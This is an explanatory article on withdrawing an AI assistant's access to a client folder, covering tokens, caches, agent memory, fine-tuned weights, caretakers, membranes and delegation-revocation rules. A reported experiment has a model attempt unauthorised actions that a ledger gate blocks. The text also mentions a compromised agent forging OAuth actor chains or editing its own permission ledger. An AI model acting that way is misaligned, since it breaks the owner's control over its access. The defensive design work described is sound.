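# Withdrawing access from AI systems that have already cached, remembered or learned the data

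## What it means to withdraw access from an AI system

Revocation means withdrawing a permission that someone validly gave. In ordinary office software this is simple. An administrator removes a person's name from a list, and the system refuses the next time that person tries to open the file. An AI assistant that works with documents also copies passages from them, writes summaries, hands parts of the task to other programs and schedules jobs for later. Removing a name from the list does not by itself delete the copies and summaries or stop the other programs and scheduled jobs.

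Suppose a hypothetical company lets its AI assistant read a client folder of 400 documents, then withdraws the permission at 09:00 on Monday. By then the assistant holds a 60-minute access token, has passed a narrower permission to a second agent, and has scheduled an export for 11:00. It has added the folder to a search index whose permissions refresh every 24 hours and written summaries to its memory. The company has also fine-tuned a support model on the documents.

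In withdrawing access, the company may want to stop the assistant from acting with the permission, for instance by running the export. It may also want to stop the assistant from reading the folder again, or from using what it has already read, including the summaries.

In *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) point out that a withdrawal can stop less the later it comes in an operation. An agent that loses access to a data source can't read from it again, but the company needs other controls over how the agent uses or shares what it has already stored. If the agent has submitted a request to another service, cancelling the agent's credential does not cancel the request, and no revocation recalls data that a recipient already has. A company that announces it has withdrawn access may therefore have stopped only future reads.

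### What a permission check can stop

A principal is any person, program or agent that can hold a permission. The assistant and the second agent are both principals. Lampson's *Protection* (1971) describes a system's permissions as a grid, with a row for each domain (roughly, each user or program with its own permissions) and a column for each protected object. Each cell lists what that domain may do to that object, such as read or write it.

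Nearly all the cells are empty, so storing the whole grid would be wasteful. The two natural ways to divide it are by column and by row. Storing each column with its resource gives an access control list (ACL), which records who may use the resource and how. Storing each row with its holder gives a set of capabilities. A capability is an unforgeable reference that both names a resource and permits its holder to use it. Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, compare it to a ticket that is sufficient proof on its own.

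The choice between an access control list (ACL) and a capability matters because a company has to find a permission before it can withdraw it. An ACL is stored with the folder, so the company can simply delete the relevant line. With a capability, the holder has the permission and may have copied it. Lampson considered it unresolved whether an owner should be able to withdraw access at all, though he noted that most systems allowed it.

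Programs that call web services usually carry tokens. An access token is a short-lived credential that a program presents with each request, and a refresh token is a longer-lived one that it trades for new access tokens. A service can often accept an access token by checking its signature and expiry time without consulting the folder's ACL, which saves a lookup. The assistant's token may therefore still open the folder at 09:20, after the company has edited the ACL. If the assistant also holds a refresh token, cancelling the access token alone achieves little, because the assistant can request another.

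ACLs, capabilities and tokens all take effect when a principal makes a request. When the assistant asks to open a document, software compares the request with a list or inspects a credential, then allows or refuses it. Access control can therefore stop the assistant from rereading a document, because every fresh read is a request. It can also stop an action, provided the action has to pass a check when it runs. The export service can block the 11:00 export if it checks the assistant's permission at that time, but the export will go ahead if the service checked only when the assistant scheduled it.

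Suppose that at 10:00 an employee asks the assistant about the client, and the assistant answers from its own summaries. No request reaches the folder, so the correct ACL doesn't block the answer, and neither would an expired token.

This gap long predates AI agents. In *A Decentralized Model for Information Flow Control*, Myers and Liskov (1997) observed that access control helps prevent the release of information but does not control where it goes afterwards, so an owner who lets another user read data has no say in how that user distributes it. They proposed attaching a label to the data that names its owners and the principals each owner allows to read it. Whatever a program computes from the data inherits these restrictions, and the system checks the label whenever the program tries to write the result somewhere.

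Labels of this kind would give the company some control over the summaries, but they were not designed to let it change its mind about who may read them. In Myers and Liskov's model, the label on a value never changes, so a program can only make a new copy with a new label. If the assistant wrote a summary at 08:30 under a label naming the assistant as a reader, the summary would still carry that label at 10:00, and someone would have to find and replace it to withdraw the assistant's access.

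The company could go further and retire the assistant. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) distinguishes this step, called de-provisioning, from revocation. Revocation ends an agent's active session, but the agent may keep its registration and its trust relationships with other systems. De-provisioning removes the agent's identity and purges it from every access control list. It also transfers or decommissions the stateful resources the agent owns, which should include the assistant's memory. It would not cover the support model, which is a separate system.

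### What the assistant has already read

Data that an AI system has read can sit in several quite different forms, and the form decides what removal would even mean.

The most temporary of these is the context window, the text that a language model can take into account in a single call. It typically holds instructions, the conversation so far, passages from documents and the results of any tools the model has used. Removing text from it is easy because the model usually carries nothing over from one call to the next, and the surrounding software assembles the context afresh each time. *RAMPART* (2026) describes a system in which a coordinating program keeps a registry of the blocks of text that will go into the context and removes a block by deleting it before the next call. The agent gets no refusal and no instruction to ignore the text, because the text is no longer in its context.

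Clearing a passage from the context has no lasting effect if the software can fetch it again. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) also notes that text in a context window carries no mark of where it came from unless the designers add one. This can make it hard to tell which passages to clear.

Data usually gets back into an AI system's context through retrieval from a search index, which is a prepared copy of the documents. The indexing software cuts each document into passages and computes an embedding for each, a list of numbers representing the passage's meaning. When a question arrives, the software computes its embedding too, finds the passages with the closest embeddings and puts them in the context. Because the search never opens the original folder, it relies on the permissions stored in the index, which in the company's case may be up to 24 hours old.

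Agent memory consists of records that an agent keeps outside its weights and reads again in later sessions. The assistant's summaries are one example. People often do not know what these records contain. Ding and colleagues cite an audit of 2,050 entries from real agent memories, in which the system had silently created 96% of the entries without the user's authorisation. Marking a record as withdrawn also does not reliably keep it out of use. In *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) tested five memory systems and found that none enforced such marks by default.

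Data is hardest to remove from a model that has been fine-tuned on it. A model's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts and that determine its output. Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples, here the 400 documents. Each document changes many weights slightly, and the changes overlap, so there is no entry for document 212 that anyone could delete. The remaining options are to retrain the model without the documents or to attempt unlearning, which means changing the trained model so that it behaves as if the data had not been in its training set.

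### Where permission and data lodge

Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, list eight stores in which a generative AI system keeps data, from the current session to the logs. They trace an erasure request through these stores and find that it stops at the model's weights. Ding and colleagues also include in an agent's lasting state its credentials, its permissions, the triggers that determine when it acts and the effects it has already had on the outside world. Someone carrying out a withdrawal needs both lists, because the company's assistant has left data in some places and authority to act in others.

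| Place | Who controls it | What removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Access token | The service that issues it and the services that accept it | Cancelling it and any refresh token behind it, or waiting for expiry |
| Passed-on permission (the second agent's) | The issuer of the permission; the second agent holds it | Revoking it too, along with anything the second agent passed on |
| Pending action (the 11:00 export) | The scheduler, or the receiving service once it has the request | Cancelling the job, or checking the permission again when the job runs |
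| Search index | The team or vendor that runs the index | Updating its permissions to hide passages from one principal; deleting passages and embeddings to remove them for all |
| Cache of answers or prompts | The company for stored answers; often the model provider for stored prompts | Invalidating the entries; with a provider, expiry and contract terms |
| Agent memory | The assistant's operator, sometimes its user | Deleting the records and whatever the agent derived from them |
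| Model weights | Whoever trains and hosts the model | Retraining or unlearning; taking the model out of service |
| Another party's copy | The recipient | The recipient's cooperation, or a contract that compels it |

Revoking the token, the second agent's permission and the export removes the authority they give, but it does not change the index, the cache, the memory or the weights.

Much of the practical difficulty is with control, as the control column shows. The company can edit the folder's ACL by itself, but it may need a vendor to refresh the index and a model provider to vouch for a cache that the company cannot inspect. Darapaneni and colleagues say that people commonly forget the provider's cache and that only contracts and attestations govern it. Even a single product may require several deletions. By Ding and colleagues' reading of OpenAI's public documentation, ChatGPT has separate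 operations for deleting something from saved memories, chat history, uploaded files and connected apps.

The stores also keep data for different lengths of time. In the sample policy that Darapaneni and colleagues wrote for an insurer's assistant, conversation history lasts 30 days, a stored answer lasts seven days or until the documents change, and a long-term memory lasts 180 days. Each use of a memory restarts the 180 days, so a summary that the assistant consults every week would never expire. Logs follow another schedule, and a legal hold can oblige the company to keep them regardless of what it has decided about the folder.

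Some copies of the data are hard to recognise. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) includes workflow rules, learned skills, cached plans and artifacts shared by several agents in its inventory for cleaning up unsafe or unauthorised state. It also recommends quarantining the material and recording its lineage before deleting it. Lineage is the record of which sources each derived copy came from, and a derived copy is any summary, embedding or cached answer that a system made from the original data. Deleting the material first may also remove the information needed to trace the remaining copies.

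Researchers have mostly studied the opposite problem, how to get agents to remember. Of the 435 works that Ding and colleagues coded, 269 dealt with retrieving stored state, 66 with forgetting it and 27 with any way to roll back its effects.

### One person's access and everyone's copy

Several of the remedies in the table destroy data, which the company may not want. On Monday it withdrew the assistant's permission to read the folder. It did not ask for the documents to be deleted, and its staff may be working from them that afternoon. Withdrawing one principal's access requires a barrier between that principal and the data. If the client had left and demanded erasure, the company would instead have had to find and delete every copy, regardless of who was entitled to read it.

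A system that serves many people often has to block access to data without deleting it. Suppose an AI assistant loses access to a client's documents, but other programs search the same index for employees who still handle that client. Deleting those documents' passages from the index would stop the employees from finding them too. The index has to keep the passages but leave them out of the assistant's results, which requires identifying who is making each request and checking their current permissions.

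Withdrawing access must also cover stored answers. A semantic cache saves money by reusing an earlier answer when someone asks nearly the same question, so it can give one person an answer written for another. An employee who lost access at 09:00 might receive at 09:30 an answer that a colleague's question produced the day before. To prevent this, Darapaneni and colleagues would partition the cache by access class, so that people with different permissions never share answers. They would also invalidate an answer when a document it cites changes or disappears.

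Summaries that draw on several documents are harder to handle. Under Myers and Liskov's rule for combined data, the result keeps every owner's restrictions, so only a principal whom all the owners accept may read it. If only Priya and Tom may read one document, and only Tom and Lena may read another, then only Tom may read a summary of both. If Tom loses access to the second document, nobody may read the summary, although Tom may still read the first document and Lena the second. The system can hide the summary or write Tom a new one from the first document. Either way, it needs lineage records showing that the second document went into the summary.

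The support model cannot separate users in this way, because its weights do not record who may see which information and it uses the same weights to answer everyone. To keep the client's documents from one employee, the company can bar that employee from the model, run a second model that was never trained on the documents, or filter the answers the employee receives. Filtering is a form of suppression, which stops a model from showing information it still holds. Retraining the model without the documents would also work, but it would remove them for every colleague who still has a right to them.

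## Issuing permissions that can be withdrawn: lessons from capability systems

The best time to prepare for withdrawing a permission is when issuing it. Operating system designers worked on this in the 1970s, when they gave programs capabilities that the programs could copy and pass on. AI agents now do much the same with credentials, and it is still easy to forget that someone may want to withdraw them. In *Delegation technologies*, Karp (2026) describes writing requirements for a working group on trusted AI agents. Karp started from a colleague's list of six aspects of sharing and had to add a seventh, revocation.

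### Why a copied capability seems impossible to take back

Saltzer and Schroeder describe a user, Doe, who lets another user, Smith, read a segment of memory and then realises that it contains confidential information. Smith has stored the capability somewhere unknown and may have given copies to other people. Doe cannot disable the capability or its copies except by destroying the segment, which also cuts off the people Doe still trusts.

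One remedy is to restrict copying. In Lampson's model, each permission can carry a copy flag, and a program can pass on only the permissions that have it. In the doctoral thesis *Naming and Protection in Extendible Operating Systems*, Redell (1974) objected that this removes much of what makes capabilities useful. A program normally hands a capability to another program by copying it, so the holder of a non-copyable capability could not have another program work on the object.

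Redell also considered searching for the copies. The owner would have to stop other programs from moving capabilities during the search, and would still miss any copy that had left the part of the system under the owner's control. The system could instead give the object a new identifier, so that every existing capability for it stopped working. That would be quick, but, like destroying the segment, it would cut off everyone.

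Capability systems can support revocation, although some researchers concluded that they could not. Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, call this conclusion the irrevocability myth and quote a paper that describes revocation in such systems as "infeasible". They accept that once a program holds a capability, nobody else can remove it, and that the capability is enough to gain access. But the owner can choose what to hand over, and it need not be a capability for the real resource.

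### A forwarder that the owner can switch off

Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol are programs, and Alice wants to let Bob use Carol for a while. Alice creates a forwarder and a revoker. She gives Bob the forwarder and keeps the revoker. Bob's messages go to the forwarder, through the revoker and on to Carol, so Bob can use the forwarder as if it were Carol. To withdraw access, Alice tells the revoker to drop its reference to Carol. Bob still has a capability to the forwarder, but his messages no longer reach Carol. If Bob has given Ted a copy of that capability, Ted loses access at the same moment, because Bob could only pass on access to the forwarder.

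Redell's thesis calls such an intermediary a caretaker. In pseudocode it takes a few lines:

```
function make_caretaker(target):

    function forward(request):
        if target is none:
            return "access withdrawn"
        return target.handle(request)

    function switch_off():
        target = none

    return forward, switch_off
```

Miller and Shapiro's *Paradigm Regained* explains how earlier analysts had "proven" that capability systems could not revoke access. The analysts had assumed that access depends only on who holds a reference to what, but it also depends on how programs behave. When Alice switches off the caretaker, Bob keeps his reference to it, but the caretaker stops passing on his requests.

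For an AI assistant, a caretaker fits naturally in a tool gateway, a program that sits between the assistant and the services it uses. The company stores the folder's real credential in the gateway and gives the assistant only `forward`. When the assistant asks to read document 212, the gateway checks that the caretaker is still on, attaches the credential and sends the request to the folder service. At 09:00 the administrator calls `switch_off`, and the gateway refuses the next read, so the company does not have to wait for any credential to expire.

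The company still has to decide what happens to a read already under way at 09:00. Saltzer and Schroeder described this problem for files in general. Letting the user finish may be unacceptable if the file turns out to be sensitive, but stopping the read at once may badly disrupt the work.

The gateway also has to be the only route to the folder service. The assistant had a 60-minute access token, so it could contact the folder service directly even after the administrator had switched off the caretaker. To prevent that, the company should have kept the token inside the gateway and set the folder service to refuse requests from anywhere else.

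Miller and colleagues think the myth persisted partly because people pictured capabilities as keys. Anyone can copy a key and give it away, and it opens the door directly, so there is no place for a forwarder. An access token is a key in this sense, a string of characters that works for whoever presents it. A designer can still put a caretaker in front of the service. In *Comparing capability systems*, a mailing-list exchange between Karp and Miller (2026), Karp remarks that caretakers are an option for any capability system.

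Switching off a caretaker cuts off everyone who uses it, so the company needs a separate one for each principal it may want to cut off separately. If the assistant and the employees' search tool shared a caretaker, cutting off the assistant would break the search tool too. Making several caretakers is simpler than making one that distinguishes between its callers, which Redell pointed out would reproduce the system's whole protection machinery. The owner can also reduce access without ending it by replacing the caretaker's target with a weaker capability, such as a read-only one.

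Forwarders add a step to every request. Redell worried that for a memory segment this step could take much longer than the access itself. Miller and colleagues reply that a system can cache the result of following the forwarders, as the capability operating systems KeyKOS and EROS do. In a mailing-list post also headed *Capability Myths Demolished*, Gutmann (2015) criticized the paper, writing that anyone can demolish "myths" by picking examples carefully and proposing solutions that need not work in practice.

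That criticism is partly valid for hardware, where a program may use a reference billions of times. It is weaker for a gateway, because checking one variable adds little overhead to a request that already crosses a network. The larger drawback of a gateway is that the company has to run it reliably and defend it well, since it holds the credentials for everything behind it.

### The membrane

The caretaker above can let through access that it can't later withdraw. Suppose the assistant requests a list of the folder's contents, and the folder service returns 400 download links, each of which works for anyone who has it. The forwarder passes the links on unchanged. When the company switches the forwarder off at 09:00, the links still work because they go directly to the folder service.

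A membrane is a caretaker that also wraps everything obtained through it. When a reply contains a capability, the membrane keeps the original and hands over a new forwarder connected to the same switch. If the assistant uses that forwarder to obtain something else, the membrane wraps that too. One switch therefore cuts off everything the assistant reached through the folder.

The membrane also wraps what the assistant passes to the folder service. If the assistant gives the service an address to notify whenever a document changes, the membrane replaces the address with a forwarder, and the notifications stop when the company turns off the switch. Without the forwarder, the service could keep sending the assistant news of the client's documents after the assistant could no longer request them.

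A gateway can wrap only what it recognises as a capability. In nearly all capability systems this is easy because, as Miller and colleagues explain, the system keeps capabilities apart from ordinary data. On the web, though, a download link is just text. A gateway can replace the links in a field meant for links, but it may miss a sharing link pasted into the middle of a document. The company can reduce the risk by having the gateway fetch each document and return its text instead of a link, though a link pasted into that text would still get through.

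### Recording where each capability came from

In a second approach, programs pass capabilities to one another directly, and the system records each transfer. Redell modelled this as a family tree, with the original capability at the root and each copy as a child of the capability it came from. Revoking a privilege from a capability also revokes it from all its descendants. If A gives copies to B and C, A can cut off B and everyone who received access through B without affecting C's access.

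The tree has to connect capabilities rather than people. Suppose D has received one capability for an object from B and another for the same object from C. When A revokes B's capability, D should lose the one from B and keep the one from C. With only a list of people to cut off, the system would have to revoke both of D's capabilities or neither.

Redell found a problem with treating every copy of a capability as a child of the original. A program that moved a capability within its own memory would copy it and discard the original, leaving the program with a child that couldn't revoke the original's other children. Redell therefore proposed two operations. One makes an equal copy, which takes the same place in the tree as the original, and the other makes a dependent copy, which the giver can later revoke. The giver has to decide when making the copy whether it may ever want the access back.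 Redell advised making the copy revocable whenever there was any doubt about the recipient.

The best-known working example is seL4, a small operating-system kernel with a machine-checked proof of correctness. The kernel stores all capabilities in its own protected memory, so a program can copy one only by calling the kernel. The kernel links each new capability to the old one in a capability derivation tree. To revoke access, the kernel follows the links from a capability and deletes all its descendants, leaving the capability itself in place. The kernel does not have to search memory, but revocation takes longer when there are more descendants.

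seL4's tree is shallower than Redell's. In most cases, a copy of a derived capability becomes its sibling and not its child. The holder of the original can delete both, but a program in the middle cannot revoke what it has passed on.

A company could keep a similar tree for its agents' permissions if every agent had to get a new token from the issuer before passing on a permission. Karp describes this exchange as the basic way to pass on a narrower permission in systems that use random tokens. But if the assistant sends its own token to the second agent, the issuer has no record of a second holder. Cancelling the token would stop both agents, and the company could not stop only one.

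### Sweeping memory for stale references

CHERI is a processor design that replaces ordinary pointers, the memory addresses programs use to find data, with capabilities. Programs use pointers constantly, so CHERI's designers did not want the processor to consult a table or follow a forwarder each time. Each capability instead contains its own permissions and has a validity bit that programs cannot forge. As Gülmez, Sturm and colleagues (2026) explain in *PICASSO*, the processor keeps no record of which capability came from which, so to revoke one, the system has to search memory for every copy and clear its validity bit.

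The purpose is to prevent a common kind of bug, in which a program uses an old pointer to a block of memory it has already freed. Because the block can be reused once it is freed, the program may read or overwrite whatever now occupies the space.

A system called Cornucopia deals with old pointers in batches:

1. It puts freed blocks in quarantine, so that the program cannot reuse them yet, and marks them on a map of memory.
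2. When the quarantine reaches a set size, it starts a sweep. According to *CHERI-D* (2026), the usual threshold is 25% of the heap, the memory that a program requests as it runs.
3. The sweep clears the validity bit of every capability that points to a marked block. *CHERI under Fault Injection* (2026) lists the places it has to cover: registers, stack, heap, global data and kernel memory.
4. Cornucopia releases the blocks for reuse.

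The first version had to pause the whole program near the end of each sweep to check anything that had changed during the sweep. Filardo, Gutstein and colleagues (2024) largely removed these pauses in *Cornucopia Reloaded*. If the program tries to load a capability from a page of memory that the sweep has not reached, the processor interrupts it so the system can check that page first.

Gülmez and colleagues measured the performance of a version based on this later design. On a standard set of processor benchmarks, it increased running time by an average of 11% on one processor core, or 8% with two, and peak memory use by 34%. Results varied widely between programs. One program, which requested about 130 million blocks, set off 2,792 sweeps and took 268% longer on a single core. In a test with the PostgreSQL database, a sweep occurred about every 20 transactions, and the database handled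 23% fewer transactions per second.

Old pointers also keep working until the sweep finishes. By default, Cornucopia caught none of the researchers' test programs that used memory after freeing it. It caught all of them when set to sweep after every free, but the researchers judged the overhead impractical. The delay is often tolerable for memory safety, because the quarantine ensures that an old pointer reaches only the old contents of a block. It would be a serious fault for the client folder, because the old contents are what the company wants to protect.

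Gülmez and colleagues' design, PICASSO, reduces the number of sweeps by restoring some of the indirection that CHERI had avoided. Each capability carries a number for the block it came from, and a table records which numbers are still valid. Freeing a block changes one entry in the table, which disables every copy of the capability at once, as a caretaker's switch does. PICASSO has about two million numbers and needs to sweep only when it runs short of them. It increased running time by an average of 5% and memory use by 8%, and the program that had needed 2,792 sweeps needed 76.

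### Choosing a design

Redell wanted revocation to take effect immediately and to apply to some holders without affecting others. The owner should not need to know where the copies had gone, and revocation should not add too much overhead. The designs meet these goals to different degrees.

| Design | When access stops | Cost | Who loses access | What the system must track |
|---|---|---|---|---|
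| Caretaker | At the next request | An extra step on every request | Everyone using that forwarder | One switch for each forwarder |
| Membrane | At the next request, including requests through items obtained earlier | The extra step, plus wrapping | Everyone using that membrane | Every capability that crosses it |
| Derivation tree | When the system has deleted the descendants | A record for every copy, and more time for larger families | One branch of the tree | The parent of every capability |
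| Sweep | When the sweep ends | On average 11% more time and 34% more memory in Gülmez and colleagues' single-core tests | Every holder of a reference to the object | Which objects to cut off, and every place a reference could be |

A gateway with a membrane suits the client folder best. The company can switch off the assistant at 09:00 without knowing where its permission has spread, and employees can go on using the folder. A derivation tree is more useful when agents often pass permissions to each other and each may need to take back what it gave. Sweeping is a poor choice here because it would cut off the employees too. The company would also have to search every machine that might hold a copy of the token, and other firms may own some of those machines.

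### Data that has already passed through

None of these designs can recall data that the holder has already copied. Redell wanted revocation to affect existing copies of a capability as if it had been weakened before it was copied. But Redell limited this goal to the permissions themselves, since revocation cannot undo what someone did with the capability in the meantime. Similarly, a CHERI sweep can disable every pointer to a block of memory that held a password, but if the program has copied the password to another block, that copy remains.

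Suppose the assistant had read all 400 documents through a well-built gateway on the Friday before. On Monday the company could use the gateway to stop it from reading any of them again, but not to remove the passages in the search index or the summaries in the assistant's memory.

The gateway can still make those copies easier to find. Every read passes through it, so it can log which documents the assistant opened and when. If the assistant opened only 30 of the 400 documents, the company can use the log to identify which 30 to look for in the assistant's memory.

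## Withdrawing permissions an agent has passed on

By 09:00 on Monday the assistant has given a second agent a narrower permission to read the client folder. When the company withdraws the assistant's permission, it has to decide whether to cancel the second agent's as well. Leaving it in place would keep part of the folder open to an agent the company may never have approved. Cancelling it automatically could also be a mistake, because someone else may have given the second agent access too. Database designers worked out rules for this in the 1970s.

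### Revoking as if the grant had never happened

*An Authorization Mechanism for a Relational Database System* (Griffiths and Wade, 1976) sets out the authorization rules for System R, a database that IBM was developing. A user who creates a table has every privilege on it and can grant those privileges to others. The creator can attach a grant option, which lets the recipient pass the privilege on. The grants form a graph, with an arrow from grantor to recipient for each grant.

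Users can revoke only the grants they made themselves. After a revocation, everyone's permissions should be what they would have been if the user had never made that grant. Suppose A creates a table and grants X access, and X then grants Y access. If A revokes X's access, Y loses access too, because without A's grant X would have had no access to pass on.

When grants run in a circle, X's grants may need to be revoked even if X still has the privilege from someone else. Suppose Y had granted the privilege back to X. After A's revocation, X would still have a grant from Y, and Y would still have one from X, so both would keep access that no longer traces back to the owner.

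System R avoids this with timestamps. When a user loses a grant, the system finds the earliest remaining grant that gives the user the same privilege with the grant option. It revokes any grants of that privilege the user made earlier, then repeats the procedure for each recipient. Y's grant to X came after X's grant to Y, so it cannot support X's grant. The system removes X's grant to Y, then removes Y's grant to X because Y has no other source.

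The original design discarded some history that it needed. If a user granted the same privilege to the same recipient twice, System R kept only the earlier timestamp. Fagin (1978), in *On an Authorization Mechanism*, showed that the system could then refuse someone a privilege they should have. Suppose the following happens:

1. At time 10, A grants a privilege to B.
2. At time 20, B grants it to D.
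3. At time 30, C, who has the privilege from A independently, also grants it to B.
4. At time 40, B grants it to D again, and the system ignores the repeat.

If A now revokes its grant from time 10, B's earliest remaining source of permission dates from time 30. The system therefore cancels the grant B made to D at time 20, and D loses access. But D should keep access, because B could have made the grant at time 40 without A's permission. Fagin's corrected version stores repeated grants separately. This matters for AI agents because an agent that requests permission again for each task will constantly produce repeated grants.

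System R also handled views, which are saved queries that show part of a table or a summary of it. If a revocation left the user who defined a view with no privileges on the underlying table, the system deleted the view and any grants of it. This ended access through the view because a view reads the table each time someone opens it. Griffiths and Wade did not try to stop authorised users from copying data into another table and sharing the copy.

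### When a second grant preserves access

*An Extended Authorization Model for Relational Databases* (Bertino, Samarati and Jajodia, 1997) gives an example in which A owns a table and lets B and C read it and pass that permission on. B grants it to D at time 40, and C does the same at time 60. D and E also make grants. B then revokes its grant to D.

| Principal | Grants received | Cascading revocation | Non-cascading revocation |
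|---|---|---|---|
| D | From B at 40, from C at 60 | Keeps access through C | Keeps access through C |
| E | From D at 50 | Loses access | Keeps access, with B as the new grantor |
| F | From D at 70 | Keeps access through D | Keeps access through D and also B |
| G | From E at 80 | Loses access | Keeps access through E |

D keeps access because it still has a path from the owner through C. E and F both received their permission from D, but only F keeps it under the cascading rule. When D made the grant to E at time 50, D's only source was B. When D made the grant to F at time 70, it also had C's permission. Without C's grant, D and F would have lost access too.

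The cascade would have the same result for D, E, F and G if A had revoked B's own permission. The company is in this situation on Monday, with the assistant as B and the second agent as D. The second agent should lose access to the folder unless another agent or employee, with authority of their own, also granted it.

Non-cascading revocation suits cases where the grants were sound and only the grantor's role has changed. Cramer, Van Hertum and colleagues, in *Resilient Delegation Revocation with Precedence for Predecessors is NP-Complete*, give the example of an employee who moves to another position, while the people who received permissions from that employee still need them. If the employee has abused the permission, it makes more sense to cancel everything the employee passed on. The company therefore needs to know why it is withdrawing the assistant's access. If the assistant's project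 has ended, the second agent may still have work to finish, but if the assistant has been leaking documents, its choice of recipients is also suspect.

The non-cascading rule makes B the grantor of E's access, even though B never chose to give it. Bertino and colleagues suggest telling B about these inherited grants or logging who originally made them.

Suppose B gave D the permission only so that D could pass it to F. B may expect F's access to end when B revokes its grant, but under the timestamp rule F keeps access because of C's grant to D. B cannot prevent or predict this without seeing D's other permissions. Griffiths and Wade therefore let users label a grant. If B's grant to D and D's grant to F carry the same label, revoking the first also removes the second, but D keeps its access through C. seL4's derivation tree similarly ties each copy to one source.

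Even with a label, B cannot end D's own access while C's grant stands, and none of these rules stops someone from granting a cancelled permission again. Preventing that requires an explicit denial. In Bertino and colleagues' model, a denial overrides every grant to the same user except the owner's rights, and lifting the denial restores whatever it had blocked. The denial does not block the people to whom that user had passed the permission, so the company would have to deny the second agent separately.

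Denials are harder to manage if each one should override only grantors whose authority depends on the person who issued the denial. Cramer and colleagues found that two of three published definitions of this rule could let someone in even though every path from the owner ran through a principal who had denied that person access. The safe definition makes checking access NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Limiting the length of delegation chains makes the problem manageable.

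### Why a list of current permissions is not enough

A system could save space by recording only who has access now. *ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) shows that this loses information about how each agent got access. Suppose an organisation gives a permission to Agent 1, which passes it to Agent 2. In a second case, the organisation also gives the permission to Agent 2 directly. Both agents have access in both cases, and a list of who can reach whom through delegation would also be identical.

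The organisation then revokes its grant to Agent 1. Agent 2 should lose access in the first version and keep it in the second. Any export Agent 2 had already scheduled should go ahead only in the second version.

Choi and colleagues use the term "residual authorization state" for the information that a system must keep. Two histories have the same residual state exactly when each possible sequence of later grants, revocations and uses would be either valid after both or invalid after both. A system may forget a difference between histories if, and only if, that difference would never affect a later decision.

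If there are N agents besides the owner and r separate rights, a system without revocation must record only which agents have each right. This takes one bit for each agent and right, or rN bits. A system with revocation must record which grants exist. Each agent could have received a right from the owner or from any of the other N − 1 agents, so there are N² possible grants of each right, and recording them takes rN² bits.

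Tracking one right among ten agents takes 10 bits without revocation and 100 with it. (Both figures leave out one extra state that the proof uses for histories containing an invalid request.) The figure of 100 applies to what the researchers call the persistent-edge rule, under which a revocation removes only the named grant. If the agent that lost access had made grants of its own, those stay on record and work again if it regains access. A cascading rule deletes them, but with ten agents this saves less than one bit, because in nearly all possible graphs of grants every agent has a path from the owner and there is nothing to delete.

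Recording who can reach whom does not solve the problem. If the owner grants a right to the first of ten agents, and each passes it to the next, there are 45 possible shortcuts, such as a direct grant from the owner to the fifth agent. None of them changes who can reach whom, yet any could later determine whether an agent keeps its access.

A hundred bits is a trivial amount of storage, and a thousand agents would need only about 125 kilobytes per right. The result is more useful as a warning that a summary such as "Agent 2 may read the folder" can be accurate and still omit the fact that will determine the outcome of the next revocation.

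An organisation can reduce the requirement by limiting each agent to one grantor at a time. Ten agents then need at most 35 bits, because each has one of ten possible grantors or none. But D could no longer hold permissions from both B and C, so if its permission came from B, revoking that grant would cut D off.

### Testing whether language models can keep track

Choi and colleagues also tested language models on pairs of invented cases. Both cases in a pair have the same agents, current permissions, later revocation and final question. Only the earlier grants differ, and they make the right answer Allow in one case and Deny in the other. A model gets credit only if it answers both correctly, so a model that always answered Deny would score zero.

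The researchers tested four open-weight models, Qwen3.6, Gemma 4, Ministral 3 and Mistral Small 4, on 16 pairs each. Given an extract of the events limited to 256 tokens, three models got no pairs right and the fourth got two. When the researchers added a trusted Allow or Deny decision for the question, the models got 15 or 16 pairs right. With a sham decision in the same format, containing no information from the ledger, every model got no pairs right.

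The contrast is weak evidence of how well the models reason. The trusted decision gave them the answer to use, and the extracts could leave out the grant that mattered. In a separate test with GPT-5.6, the extracts for the two cases in each pair were identical, so no model could have answered both correctly. With the full history, GPT-5.6 got 30 of 32 pairs right.

In a harder test, the models had to keep the record themselves. Qwen and Gemma read events eight at a time, rewrote their notes after each batch within a limit of 1,024 tokens, and then answered questions about a later revocation. Qwen got 57 of 96 pairs right using its own notes and 94 using an exact ledger, which fitted within the same limit. Gemma got 61 right using its own notes and 88 using the ledger. Gemma sometimes kept a grant in its notes but dropped the earlier grant it depended on. In one group of cases, Gemma's notes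 passed the researchers' checks in 30 pairs, but it answered only 15 of those correctly.

The cases were synthetic and the samples small, so the exact rates may not apply to other models or to real permission records. The results of a final experiment depended less on the model's ability. Qwen attempted eight unauthorised actions in 128 cases, and software that simply followed its decisions carried out all eight. In a separate run, a gate checked each proposed action against a trusted ledger. Qwen again attempted eight unauthorised actions, but the gate blocked them all.

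The company should therefore keep its ledger in software outside the model and check it before each action. For every grant, the ledger needs:

- who made the grant and who received it
- the folder and the operations it covers
- when it starts and expires, and where it falls in the order of events
- whether the recipient may pass it on
- which earlier grant gave the grantor the authority to make it
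- whether anyone has revoked it

Repeated grants need separate entries in the ledger, for the reason Fagin identified. The company also has to protect the ledger from the agents, since an agent that could edit it could give itself a new source of authority.

### What OAuth tokens record

Many web services issue tokens under OAuth, a framework that lets one program use a service on someone's behalf. In *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, a 2020 standard, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, defines how a program trades one token for another. The assistant could send its token to the authorisation server, the system that issues tokens, and obtain a narrower one for the second agent. The new token can include an `act` field, short for "actor", that records who is acting for whom:

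```
{
  "sub": "employee-17",
  "act": {
    "sub": "second-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "assistant" }
  }
}
```

Here the second agent is using the token on behalf of employee 17, and the assistant acted before it.

This record alone is a poor basis for revocation. Sweeney (2026), in *Credential Delegation Protocol for AI Agents in Multi-System Environments*, notes that the standard treats the nested actors as informational and leaves revocation to whoever builds the system. A compromised agent can also submit two tokens from unrelated delegations and receive a properly signed token describing a chain that never existed. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, add that the standard has no common rules for extending and validating a chain across several exchanges. According to McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile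 for Delegation*, different kinds of token also represent the actors inconsistently.

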